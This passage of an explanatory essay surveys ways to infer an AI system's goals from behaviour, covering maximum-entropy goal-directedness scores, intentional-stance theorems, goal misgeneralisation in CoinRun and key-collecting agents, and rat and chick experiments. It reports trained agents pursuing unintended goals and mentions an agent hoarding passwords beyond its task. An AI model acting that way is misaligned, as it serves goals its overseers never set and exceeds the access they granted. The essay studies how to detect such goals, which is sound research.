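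They also prove that multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. This is true because a new β is chosen for each utility function. If we fixed β at 1, the mouse would score 0.17 with the original utilities and −0.13 with utilities of +2 and −2. It would seem to have a goal on the first scale and to be worse than chance on the second, even though its behaviour was the same.

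### From ten runs to a score

The 0.19 is for a mouse with a known long-run success rate of 0.8. Over ten runs it adds up to 1.9 nats, which corresponds to the factor of about seven we found earlier when comparing such a mouse with the coin-tosser. The Bayesian factors for the same record were 4.4 and 2.1. MEG gives the largest of the three because it uses the best-fitting success rate, whereas Orseau and colleagues average over all possible rates.

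MacDermott and colleagues say that if we have only a set of trajectories, averaging over them gives an unbiased estimate of the score. That seems to be true only if β is fixed in advance or fitted to other runs. This matters when there are few runs. If we fit β to the same ten runs that we score, a mouse that tosses a coin will get an average score of about 0.05 nats per run, although its true score is zero, because chance rarely produces exactly five successes. With a thousand runs the error would be negligible.

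### The algorithm for longer tasks

Most behaviour involves a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm for *Markov decision processes*, tasks in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. It repeats the following steps:

1. Start with some value of β.
2. Work backwards from the last decision, giving each action a "soft value" *Q*:

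$$Q_t(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[U_t + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_{t+1}(a' \mid s')}\right]$$

3. Let the model choose each action with probability proportional to *e* to the power β*Q*.
4. Subtract the model's expected utility from the actual policy's. Raise β if the difference is positive, lower it if negative, and repeat from step 2 until the difference disappears.

The logarithm in the second step is a softened maximum. When β is large, the result is close to the value of the best next action, as in ordinary planning. When β is small, worse actions count for more because the model gives them a higher probability.

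For the mouse, the difference at β = 0 is 0.6 − 0. If we add the whole difference to β each time, β goes from 0 to 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68, towards 0.693. For a perfect mouse, β would rise without limit, but the score would still settle at 0.69. There is only one peak, so the starting point doesn't matter.

If the utility function is unknown, a second version of the algorithm adjusts it along with β, for example by representing it as a neural network and changing the network's weights. This search can get stuck on a mediocre utility function, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score.

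### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid 4 squares high and 10 wide. A program starts in the top left corner and should reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the program one square further up than its chosen move would take it. The program receives +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

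As the program's actions were made more random in one experiment, the score for the known rewards fell from 2.4 nats with 10% random actions to 0.2 with 50%, and to almost nothing from 70% upwards. The score for an unknown utility function fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to about 0.1. A measure of goal-directedness should fall in this way, because a nearly random policy isn't pursuing anything.

The size of the initial drop is more surprising. An optimal policy scored 37.8 for the same rewards, so making just one action in ten random apparently removes more than nine tenths of the score. The reason may be that the maximum entropy model treats mistakes as less likely the more reward they lose, while this program made mistakes just as often beside the cliff as elsewhere. A model random enough to predict the falls would then be too random to predict the program's other actions. Orseau and colleagues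 assume that mistakes are equally likely however much reward they lose, which would have suited this program better. So a low MEG score can mean that a system has the goal but makes mistakes in a way the model doesn't predict.

The other experiment used optimal policies and extended the goal region from one square to four.

| Goal squares | Score for the known rewards | Score for an unknown utility function |
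|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues explain that a larger goal is easier to reach, so more policies do well and doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. As the goal grows, the score for the known rewards falls as this implies, apart from a small rise at four squares. The other score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares describes this policy better than the actual rewards do. The goal that best fits a system's behaviour may therefore be narrower than the one it was trained on.

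With one goal square, the score for an unknown utility function is lower than the score for the known rewards. If the network could represent those rewards, they would be among the candidates, so the true score for an unknown utility function should not be lower. The search probably stopped before finding the best fit.

### Where the score misleads

A mouse that walks away from the cheese eight times in ten also scores 0.19. This follows from the result about scale, because multiplying the utilities by −1 turns a mouse that seeks cheese into one that avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident, and that avoiding cheese so reliably is no more accidental than finding it. The two mice can be told apart by making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance.

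A more serious problem is that if we let the utility function depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score. We only have to suppose that the system wants to do precisely what it does. For this reason MacDermott and colleagues say that it wouldn't be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. The utility function should concern something else, such as the states of the world that follow. But if we leave out the variable that the system really cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. (By a related result, the score is zero for anything the system can't affect.)

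The algorithms also require access to the system's environment, or at least a good simulation of it, to find out what a soft-optimal policy would achieve. This is easy with a 40-square grid but much harder with a company's pricing program, because the owner can't rerun last year's market with a different policy. MacDermott and colleagues add that the calculation may be impractical for large problems, and describe their own experiments as preliminary.

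The score covers only the situations the system encounters. Two programs with nearly identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves lead them into different parts of the environment.

### Every system is optimal for something

Anyone who uses either method has to choose a list of goals. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask what happens if we allow any goal and any beliefs. They suppose we know a system's complete behaviour, meaning the probability of each action after every possible history, but nothing about its insides. They look for imaginary worlds in which no other behaviour could do better.

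They call such a world a *teleo-environment*. It responds to the system's actions, and at each step it may produce a success signal, which the system can't detect. A system is optimal for this world if no other behaviour is more likely to produce at least one success. We can then consistently say that the system believes it is in that world and is trying to succeed there. The imaginary world doesn't have to resemble the real one, and a system is usually optimal for many such worlds.

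Every system has at least one such interpretation. If success never happens, all behaviour is equally good and therefore optimal. This interpretation is as uninformative as a utility function that assigns zero to every outcome. We could instead require the behaviour to be the *only* optimal one, so that someone who knew the beliefs and the goal could work out exactly what the system would do. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that a system meets this condition if and only if it is deterministic.

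The blind cleaning robot, which moves left seven times and then down seven times, shows how half of the proof works. In one possible world, each step produces a success with probability 3/4 as long as the robot has made exactly those moves and then stayed still, but after a wrong move no later step can produce one. The blind robot is certain to succeed eventually in this world. A robot whose first move is wrong has only a 3/4 chance, because the first signal arrives together with that move. The blind robot therefore behaves perfectly for a system that believes it must make those fourteen moves or lose any further chance of success.

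The other half concerns random behaviour, such as that of a mouse that walks towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it otherwise. In any imaginary world, its chance of success is a weighted average of the chances for a mouse that always walks towards the cheese and one that always walks away. It can therefore never be the unique best solution, just as the in-between action in the first section could not.

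Random behaviour isn't always a sign of a weak goal, because a system with limited abilities may do best by acting randomly. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle from game theory about an absent-minded driver on a motorway with identical exits. He wants the second exit but can't remember whether he has passed any. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses them all. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, he succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 1/2. For a driver without memory, tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal behaviour, even though it succeeds just a quarter of the time.

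### Beliefs that depend on the goal

If we attribute beliefs to a system, we should be able to say how they change as it learns. McGregor and colleagues prove that when a behaviour is optimal for some imaginary world, the rest of the behaviour after each step is optimal for an updated version of that world. To get the updated version, we apply Bayes's rule to the system's actions and observations, but also assume that no success has happened yet, even if one has.

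Their example shows why. On the first step, a system succeeds with probability 0.9 and moves to place X, or fails and moves to place Y. It can't tell which place it is in. It succeeds on the second step only if it does A in X or B in Y. If the system needs only one success, it should do B, which guarantees one because the system has already succeeded if it is in X. A is more likely to succeed on the second step, since the system is probably in X, but it leaves the chance of at least one success at 0.9.

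An observer who saw the system choose B, and assumed that it wanted a success on that particular step, would conclude that it thought it was in Y. In fact it might be well aware that it was probably in X. Behaviour alone seldom reveals what a system believes unless we know what it wants, and the reverse is also true. (The rule for updating isn't guaranteed to work for every kind of limited system. It fails for the absent-minded driver.)

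McGregor and colleagues show that any deterministic behaviour is what some agent would do, so we cannot pick out the agents among deterministic systems by watching how they behave. They say this result is, in a sense, a "no-go theorem", and present it as a challenge for approaches like that of Orseau and colleagues.

The challenge seems weaker if we also compare how simple the descriptions are. To describe the blind robot's imaginary world, we have to list the robot's moves, so the goal description is no shorter than the device description. But "It wants to win at Go" is far shorter than AlphaGo's weights. Still, the theorem shows that we need simplicity, or some restriction on which goals we consider, to separate agents from devices. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet use their framework to tell which of the permitted interpretations are useful, and that this distinction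 is a crucial part of Dennett's idea. They suspect that the answer has to do with limits on what a system can compute.

### Does a good fit show that the goal is real?

A short, natural goal may predict a system's behaviour much better than any mechanical description we can think of. People disagree about whether this shows that the system really has the goal, and the dispute has become more pressing with AI. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) holds that if it is useful, and perhaps indispensable, to explain AI systems as agents, this is at least good evidence that they really are intentional agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reads Dennett in the opposite way, taking the intentional stance to be a practical strategy that implies nothing about a system's real nature. On this reading, sophisticated behaviour that invites us to adopt the stance isn't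 evidence of intentionality as such.

Dennett described two views of belief that roughly match these positions. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that an observer can make a good guess about. On the second, it is more like having style or talent, which depends partly on interpretation. Dennett's own position lies between them. In an outline for students, Protevi (2016) summarises it as the view that an intentional system is simply any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well. On his view, the pattern is real even if a Martian fails to notice it, but there is no further fact about belief behind it.

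The disagreement between the 2026 papers therefore depends on what it means to "really" have a goal. If it only means behaving in a way that the goal predicts well, a good fit shows that the system has the goal. If it means having an internal representation of the outcome, a good fit is some evidence, but its strength depends on whether a system without that representation would behave the same way. The goal of winning predicts the strong moves of AlphaGo's policy network whether or not anything in the network represents winning.

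## Deciding which goal a system has

A goal can fit a system's behaviour well and still be the wrong one. The mouse that reaches the cheese eight times in ten may want that piece of cheese, any food, or an end to its hunger. It may also keep looking in a corridor that has no cheese. Philosophers argued about such cases long before anyone had a formula for goal-directedness, and the formulas have the same problems.

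### Looking for cheese that isn't there

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote in 1943 that an object can attain a goal only if signals from the goal direct it at some point. A mouse searching for cheese in an empty corridor gets no such signals. That is consistent with their claim, since the mouse never attains a goal. But their definition of purposeful behaviour also requires a relation to something else, and here there is no cheese for the mouse to be related to.

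Taylor's "Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness" (1950) attacked the 1943 account, and Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in reply that he seemed to object to nearly everything in it. Taylor held that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. He used "belief" broadly. If a man's chair collapses under him, we can say he believed it would hold, even if he never thought about it. Israel Scheffler's "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959) used the term "missing goal-object" for the difficulty the 1943 account has when the thing sought, such as a piece of cheese, doesn't exist. Taylor's view avoids this difficulty because the desire and belief can exist without the object. Perry's older view, in "Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation", also avoids it. He held that an action has a purpose when it occurs because it agrees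 with what the agent expects.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise the problem again in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They point out that in a grid without cheese, every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering looks the same as pursuing it.

MEG, which measures how much better than chance a goal predicts a policy, is zero for this mouse. MacDermott and colleagues prove that it is zero for any system and any utility function that the system's decisions can't affect. Every policy then has the same expected utility. The most random policy with that utility chooses every action equally often, so it is the only policy in the maximum entropy policy set, and the goal predicts the system's actions no better than chance.

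A score of zero means that knowing the goal does not help predict the behaviour, whether or not a higher score was possible. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get here, so all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese. The scores are equal, but by this measure none of the behaviours is directed at the cheese at all. The objection would work against a measure that counted all optimal behaviour as goal-directed, since all behaviour in an empty grid is optimal.

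They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it walks. They aren't sure the proof covers this case, because the mouse's choices do lead to different states on the way. Even if the theorem as stated doesn't apply, the argument behind it does, because it requires only that every policy has the same expected utility. The score is again zero, unless the observer's utility function depends on the route.

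A better objection to the zero is that the score drops to it abruptly, without any change in the mouse's behaviour. Suppose an experimenter always releases the smell of cheese at one end of the corridor but puts real cheese there in only a fraction *q* of the runs, and the mouse can't tell which. Walking towards the smell has an expected utility of 2*q* − 1, and walking away has −1. The gap of 2*q* shrinks as cheese becomes rarer, but the fitted rationality parameter β rises to compensate. A mouse that follows the smell eight times in ten therefore scores 0.19 nats whether there is cheese in every run or in one run in a thousand. When *q* reaches zero, the same behaviour scores zero.

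The natural remedy is to calculate the score for the corridor as the mouse believes it to be. If the smell has always meant cheese in the mouse's experience, the mouse scores 0.19 in the empty corridor too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) builds this idea into its definitions, under which an AI system maximises expected utility according to its own world model, whether or not that model is right.

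The drawback is that someone now has to say what the system believes. McGregor and colleagues showed that an observer who is free to attribute any beliefs can make any behaviour look optimal. So the attributed beliefs need evidence other than the behaviour they are meant to explain, such as the system's training history or observations of its internals.

### This cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger

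Scheffler also described a difficulty of multiple goals, where the same behaviour may fit several goals at once. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, whether it would still go for the cheese if it could eat it only later, which it would choose if the cheese were separated from its proteins, and whether the legal rights to the cheese would satisfy it. More generally, they ask how to distinguish a goal described by *n* propositions from one described by the same propositions and one more. For example, a tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin.

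We can often tell which of two goals a system has by finding a situation in which they would lead to different actions. If a well-fed mouse ignores the cheese, its goal was probably to end its hunger rather than to get cheese. If two goals predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, an observer who only wants predictions can use either.

This reply doesn't fully answer Rajcic and Søgaard, because there is always another proposition to add and nobody can run all the tests. But an observer usually needs only enough tests to rule out the mistakes that would matter for their purpose. Someone choosing bait for a trap needs to know whether the mouse prefers cheese to peanut butter, whereas someone sealing a hole in the kitchen wall doesn't.

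### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed how a serious mistake of this sort can arise in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for getting the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" fitted the program's behaviour equally well.

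Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The program generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, and was still good at avoiding obstacles. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The program keeps its abilities in the new conditions but uses them for something other than the intended goal.

Counting how often a program gets the coin can give the wrong impression of its goal. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a program trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had been moved. The baseline program got it in 55.50%, because a coin is often on the way to the end. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. A second program, trained with a different method, would go back for a coin in a situation where the standard program stayed stuck at the end. Going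 back is much better evidence that the coin is the goal, since a program that only goes right wouldn't do it.

Langosco and colleagues tested one of the alternatives to "go to the end", the possibility that the program had learned to go to the wall. They made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the program reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. But the program also contains a *critic*, a part that estimates how much reward is coming. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. An observer who looked at the critic would therefore have inferred a different goal from one who watched the program move, and neither would have inferred that the goal was the coin.

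In another of their experiments, a program learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that is aware only of searching for something yellow, and say that it may still be directed at cheese. On their view, a goal depends on the animal's surroundings as well as on what is inside it. That is a reasonable way to talk about a mouse in a world where the yellow things are cheese, but it would be a poor guide to what the mouse will do where other things are yellow too.

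More varied training helps separate the candidate goals. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that programs trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. In a maze where the cheese was initially always in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to considerably enlarge the area where it could appear before the program stopped relying on its location.

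They also applied Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to a small grid. After the goal had moved, the comparison gave a policy that went to the old location a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, the same as a policy that went to the right place. This was correct, because both policies were pursuing something, but the probability alone does not show that they were pursuing different things.

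### Means that look like ends

A mouse that wants to avoid being hungry tomorrow has to get the cheese today. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, by their measure, its behaviour will look at least as directed at getting the cheese as at avoiding hunger, so the measure can't single out avoiding hunger as the mouse's goal.

Their theorem concerns a decision *D*, a final state *T* and an intermediate state *S* that *screens off* the final one. This means that once we know the intermediate state, learning what the system decided tells us nothing more about the final state. The theorem says that

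$$D \perp T \mid S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{MEG}_T(D) \le \text{MEG}_S(D)$$

where each score is for the best-fitting utility function on the state in question.

To see why, suppose the mouse has a 90% chance of being well fed tomorrow if it gets the cheese and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Being well fed is worth 1 and being hungry is worth 0. We can turn this into a utility function on the cheese by giving each result its expected value for tomorrow, which is 0.9 for getting the cheese and 0.1 for missing it. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both functions. A goal about cheese can therefore give us every prediction that a goal about tomorrow can, so the best prediction from goals about cheese must be at least as good as the best from goals about tomorrow.

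A more specific goal can also score higher. In the example with three doors, two of which lead to cheese, a mouse that always takes the same good door scores 0.41 nats for the goal of getting cheese. It scores 1.10 nats, the maximum, for the goal of entering that one room, though it may simply have a habit of using that door. The room the mouse enters determines whether it gets cheese, so the room screens off the cheese. A finer description of the outcome can never lower the score when it screens off the coarser one, so we can't use the score alone to decide when to stop adding detail. We also need a preference for simpler goals or a test with the rooms rearranged.

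The screening-off condition matters. In the original corridor, the cheese is on the left in half of the runs and on the right in the others. The mouse's final position comes before the eating but doesn't screen it off, because the cheese might be at either end. A utility function on position alone must rank the two ends the same way in every run, whatever the mouse smells. The mouse goes to each end equally often, so its score for position is zero, although its score for cheese is 0.19. If the intermediate state consists of the positions of both mouse and cheese, the score is 0.19 again.

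MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we don't have to look arbitrarily far into the future for signs of a goal. A system directed at some result next week must look at least as directed at tomorrow's state, if we describe that state fully enough. But a high score for tomorrow's state doesn't show that the system pursues it for its own sake. An AI agent may collect passwords only to finish a task and stop when it no longer needs them, or it may collect them whether it needs them or not.

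Langosco and colleagues found a program of the second kind. It had to collect keys in a maze and use them to open chests, but only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so a program that collected every key it could find did well. The researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests. The program went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it already had. Its success at opening chests during training could not have shown anyone that keys had become something like an end in themselves.

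### What behaviour can and can't rule out

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out a system's reward function from its behaviour. In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, as summarised by Langosco and colleagues, distinguished two reasons why the answer may not be unique. Some reward functions differ only in ways that never affect behaviour, such as when one is twice the other. These differences are harmless, and MEG is designed to ignore them. Other reward functions agree in the situations we have observed but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere, as "get the coin" and "go right" do. To tell these apart, we need to observe the system in new situations, because more data from the old ones won't help.

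The observer can also be wrong about how the system turns its goals into actions, a problem that Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied in 2023. If a mouse walks away from cheese eight times out of ten, an observer who assumes it can follow a smell will conclude that it dislikes cheese, while one who thinks it confuses left with right will conclude that it likes cheese.

Even if we know a system's goal, we may not be able to predict what it will do in new conditions, because we don't know enough about its beliefs. Bellot and colleagues calculate how much we can predict from its past behaviour. They assume that the system's world model is *grounded*, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment.

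Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. For the two in five patients who have a certain level of blood pressure, A always works and B works half the time. The hospital now wants to use the system for people taking another drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. Which treatment will the system choose?

The training data show what happens to the two in five who were already at that level, but not how the other three in five would respond if their blood pressure changed, so a grounded model could contain any answer. If, in the model, A would fail for all of those three and B would work, A has an expected success rate of 0.4 and B has 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. If the reverse holds, A has 1.0 and B has 0.2. A's advantage in the system's model could therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, and we can't rule out either choice.

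When we know nothing else about the patient, we can be sure that the system won't choose B if

$$P_A(z, \text{success}) \;>\; P_B(z, \text{success}) + 1 - P_B(z)$$

where *z* is the new blood pressure level and the probabilities come from the training environment. The left side is the worst case for A and the right side is the best case for B. In the example, 0.4 is less than 0.8, so the condition fails. If nine in ten patients had already been at that level, and the treatments worked equally well for them, the comparison would be 0.9 against 0.55, and we could rule out B. So past behaviour is a better guide when the new condition was already common. Watching the system in several environments can also narrow the range. If all we know is that something about blood pressure will change, no record of behaviour rules out any choice.

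These results assume that we know what the system is maximising. Bellot and colleagues also consider a medical AI that has learned its own notion of health, which may not match the measured one. If the two notions agree at least 90% of the time when the measured one counts a patient as healthy, the guaranteed lower limit on A's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If we know nothing about how they are related, it falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and we cannot use the system's behaviour to predict what it will do next. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, but this was a feature of the levels and did not establish what the program's goal was.

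No amount of behavioural evidence can settle some questions about a system's intentions. Bellot and colleagues say that a system intends to be fair if, in its own model, each person would get the same expected utility had they belonged to a different group. If someone's actual expected utility is 0.7, their theorem shows only that the difference between the counterfactual and actual values lies between −0.7 and 0.3. This range always includes zero, so behaviour alone can never prove that the system intends to be unfair. The range also always has a width of 1, so behaviour can't prove that the system is close to fair either.

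### A measure of fit or a piece of evidence

Because of problems like these, Rajcic and Søgaard say that a score measures only how well a model fits a system. They argue that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

One of their examples shows how much the model can matter. Two mice are competing for the same cheese, and one walks away. It may be bad at following a smell, or bluffing to mislead the other. A model with only one mouse can't represent the bluff, so the walk is scored as a failure. A model with both mice has to include what each expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch how such behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents. They don't reject the scores altogether, but want people to state their assumptions and use the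 scores only in suitable cases.

MacDermott and colleagues recommend reading a score as the evidence that the chosen variables provide about a policy's goal-directedness, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. The evidence is specifically against random behaviour, so a high score for "get the coin" would have been good evidence that the CoinRun program wasn't acting randomly, but no evidence that it was trying to get the coin.

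The two readings differ over whether the score is evidence of any fact about the system. CoinRun seems to favour MacDermott and colleagues. The program's weights did not change between training and the test, so it must already have been disposed to run past a misplaced coin while both goals still fitted its behaviour perfectly. That disposition was a fact about the program that the fit didn't show. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept this and still say that "go right" is only another description that fits the levels tried so far. That is true, but someone deciding whether to use the program on new levels needs to know about the disposition, whether or not they call it a goal.

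MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a system's true goals might be the ones that still predict its behaviour in changed circumstances, while spurious goals predict it only in the original ones. Their definition of MEG doesn't make this distinction. They propose also calculating MEG under deliberate interventions, but leave that to future work.

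## Changing the consequences to see whether behaviour follows

However many times we watch a mouse walk down the original corridor, we can't tell whether it wants the cheese or turns towards the smell by reflex. But we can change what the walk leads to, or make the cheese unappealing to the mouse. A mouse that walks because of what it will get should stop once it has learned about the change, whereas one acting by reflex should keep walking because the smell is the same.

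Psychologists who study animal learning use both versions of this test. In effect, they check the second condition in Wright's formula, that a system does something *because* doing so tends to bring about the goal.

### Making the food unpleasant

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then let some of the rats eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After several rounds, these rats ate fewer pellets. A comparison group had the pellets and the illness at separate times. In the final test the rats could press the lever, but no pellets came. The rats that had fallen ill after eating pellets pressed less than the comparison group. Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*.

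The test had to be run without pellets. Otherwise, a rat could have pressed less simply because pressing had just brought it a food it disliked. As it was, no rat had ever got a disliked pellet by pressing the lever. The rats had learned first that pressing brings pellets and later that the pellets are nasty, and their pressing changed as if they had put the two together.

The effect can also be specific to one act, and it works in both directions. In another set of experiments, thirsty rats learned several responses, each of which produced an outcome containing one of two flavours. The rats made fewer of the responses that had produced a flavour if the experimenters then paired it with illness, and more if they paired it with sucrose. A general loss of energy wouldn't explain either result.

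In 1982 Adams reported that long training can remove the effect. The rats no longer want the food, but they keep pressing the lever. Psychologists then call the pressing a *habit*, meaning that the sight of the lever triggers it and the rat doesn't evaluate the result. Rats that have had amphetamine beforehand can show the same insensitivity after only a little training. Because the same rat can press to get food one month and out of habit the next, a result from this test applies only to the act tested, at that stage of training. A log of the rat's presses and pellets might look the same throughout.

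Behaviour that doesn't change isn't always habitual, either. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* argues that many experiments found no effect because they hardly reduced the value of the outcome. In one experiment, people smoked a cigarette before the test. Their craving fell, but cues associated with tobacco still prompted them to work for it as much as before. They also kept working for tobacco at a rate above 40% whatever cue they saw, which suggests they still wanted it. Smokers know they will soon want another cigarette, so the work may have been sensible. Even a rat that has been ill may have little reason to stop working for food, since it can leave the pellet in the food tray.

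### Breaking the link between act and outcome

The other version leaves the food alone and changes what the act does. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* uses the standard measure of how much an act matters:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{act}) - P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{no act})$$

Suppose a press brings food with probability 0.4 and food never comes otherwise, so Δ*P* is 0.4. The experimenter then starts giving free food, also with probability 0.4, when the rat hasn't pressed. Food follows a press as often as before, but Δ*P* has fallen to zero because the rat would get just as much food by sitting still. If free food comes with probability 0.6, Δ*P* is −0.2 and each press reduces the food the rat gets on average.

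Unlike devaluation, this change, called *contingency degradation*, tests whether an animal presses because pressing makes a difference. If it does, it now has a reason to stop, which it wouldn't have if it simply repeated whatever food has followed. The study's title suggests that people can know the link has gone without their behaviour reflecting it, so asking them isn't a substitute for watching them. *The three principles of action* mentions a harsher version, in which pressing the lever stops food from arriving.

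Researchers can run both tests on the same animals. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* describes a design in which rats learn two actions, pressing a lever and pushing a tilting device. The experimenters devalue one outcome and let the rats choose between the actions without giving any food. After retraining the rats, they degrade the link between one action and its outcome and offer the same choice again. A rat could fail one test and pass the other, which a single measure of goal-directedness would hide.

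### Chicks and a runaway food cup

An animal can clearly be pursuing something and still fail to get it. *An approach through the looking-glass* (Hershberger, 1986) describes an experiment in which forty hungry chicks were placed one at a time in a long, narrow alley with a food cup they had already learned to eat from. Photocells tracked each chick's shadow, and a motor moved the cup whenever the chick moved. For half the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far.

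If one of these chicks steps 1 cm towards the cup, the cup retreats by 2 cm and the gap grows by 1 cm. If the chick steps 1 cm away, the cup follows by 2 cm and the gap shrinks by 1 cm, so the chick can reach the food only by walking away from it. For the other chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they had to walk further than usual but could still reach the food by walking towards it.

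Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute in each to reach the cup. For half of each group only the cup moved, and for the other half a box moved too, so that everything the chick could see moved with the cup. Hershberger then switched the motor off and tested the chicks in the motionless alley.

| Movement of the cup | What moved with it | Trials on which the chick reached the food | Success with the motor off |
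|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as far as the chick | All the visible surroundings | 22% | 97% |
| Twice as far as the chick | Nothing | 35% | 100% |
| Half as far as the chick | All the visible surroundings | 94% | 96% |
| Half as far as the chick | Nothing | 99% | 100% |

The chicks in the first two rows kept chasing the cup, which drove it away, and some ran so fast that they slipped and fell. In the earlier feedback example, each correction subtracted *k* times the error. Here *k* is negative, so each correction adds to the error.

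The chicks whose cup moved alone improved at first. They learned to head for a piece of shiny tape on the wall, which marked the spot where they and the cup would meet. As they got better at this, they began to turn towards the cup too soon, and once they had turned, they chased it away again. By the ninth day they were doing worse than the chicks whose whole surroundings moved.

One chick in that other group mastered the task, failing only 6 of its last 60 trials. It held its head high and stepped sideways until a piece of tape above the cup was straight in front of it, then lowered its head and ate. When it lowered its head too early or too late, it saw the cup and chased it like the others, but soon gave up and went back to sidestepping. So even this chick seems to have learned to avoid triggering the old response rather than to change it.

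Hershberger concluded that a chick controls what it sees rather than directly controlling its muscles. In this case it tries to make the cup look larger, and its legs move in whatever way normally does that. On this reading the chick has an intention but can't choose new means when the usual ones stop working. The chicks would count as purposeful under the 1943 definition, since feedback from the cup guided every step. But anyone who inferred that they would do whatever brought food would have been wrong on about seven trials in ten.

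### A belief and a desire

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend two criteria that they had proposed in 1990. They think we should explain an animal's act by its intentions only if experiments show that the act rests on both of the following, and on a rational connection between them:

- a belief that the act causes access to some outcome, so that the act changes when it no longer has that effect;
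- a desire for the outcome, so that the act changes when the outcome loses its value.

The chicks fail the test for belief. Allen and Bekoff objected that the chicks may still have believed that approaching food gets it. They reached the food on roughly 30% of trials, which might be enough to sustain that belief.

Heyes and Dickinson respond with the example of a pigeon that had taken to pecking at a small visual signal that always came before food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The signal lost its attraction and the pecking died away. Food then followed the signal again, and the pecking returned. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it believed that pecking caused food, the meals it got without pecking should have weakened that belief, yet those meals restored the pecking. The chicks whose cup moved alone fit this pattern fairly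 well, because they went back to chasing the cup after they had learned to get food by walking away.

Allen and Bekoff also wanted more attention to an animal's evolutionary history. Heyes and Dickinson argue that this history is a reason to test animals under unnatural conditions. Evolution has made reflexes that suit an animal's normal surroundings, so in those surroundings a reflex will look just as rational as a considered act. An experimenter can tell the two apart only by giving acts consequences that they don't have in nature. Heyes and Dickinson worry that without such conditions people will explain everything by intentions, including the way sunflowers turn to the light.

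They admit that their criteria can produce false negatives. Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to press for sugar solution, then made them thirsty, expecting them to value the solution differently. The rats' behaviour changed only if they had previously tasted sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Bernard Balleine found something similar in 1992, when he trained well-fed rats to press for an unfamiliar food and then let them get hungry. They pressed more only if they had already eaten that food while hungry. In both experiments, rats passed the test if they had learned what the outcome was worth to them in their new condition, so it would have been a mistake to conclude that the rats without that experience had no goal.

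### A causal definition

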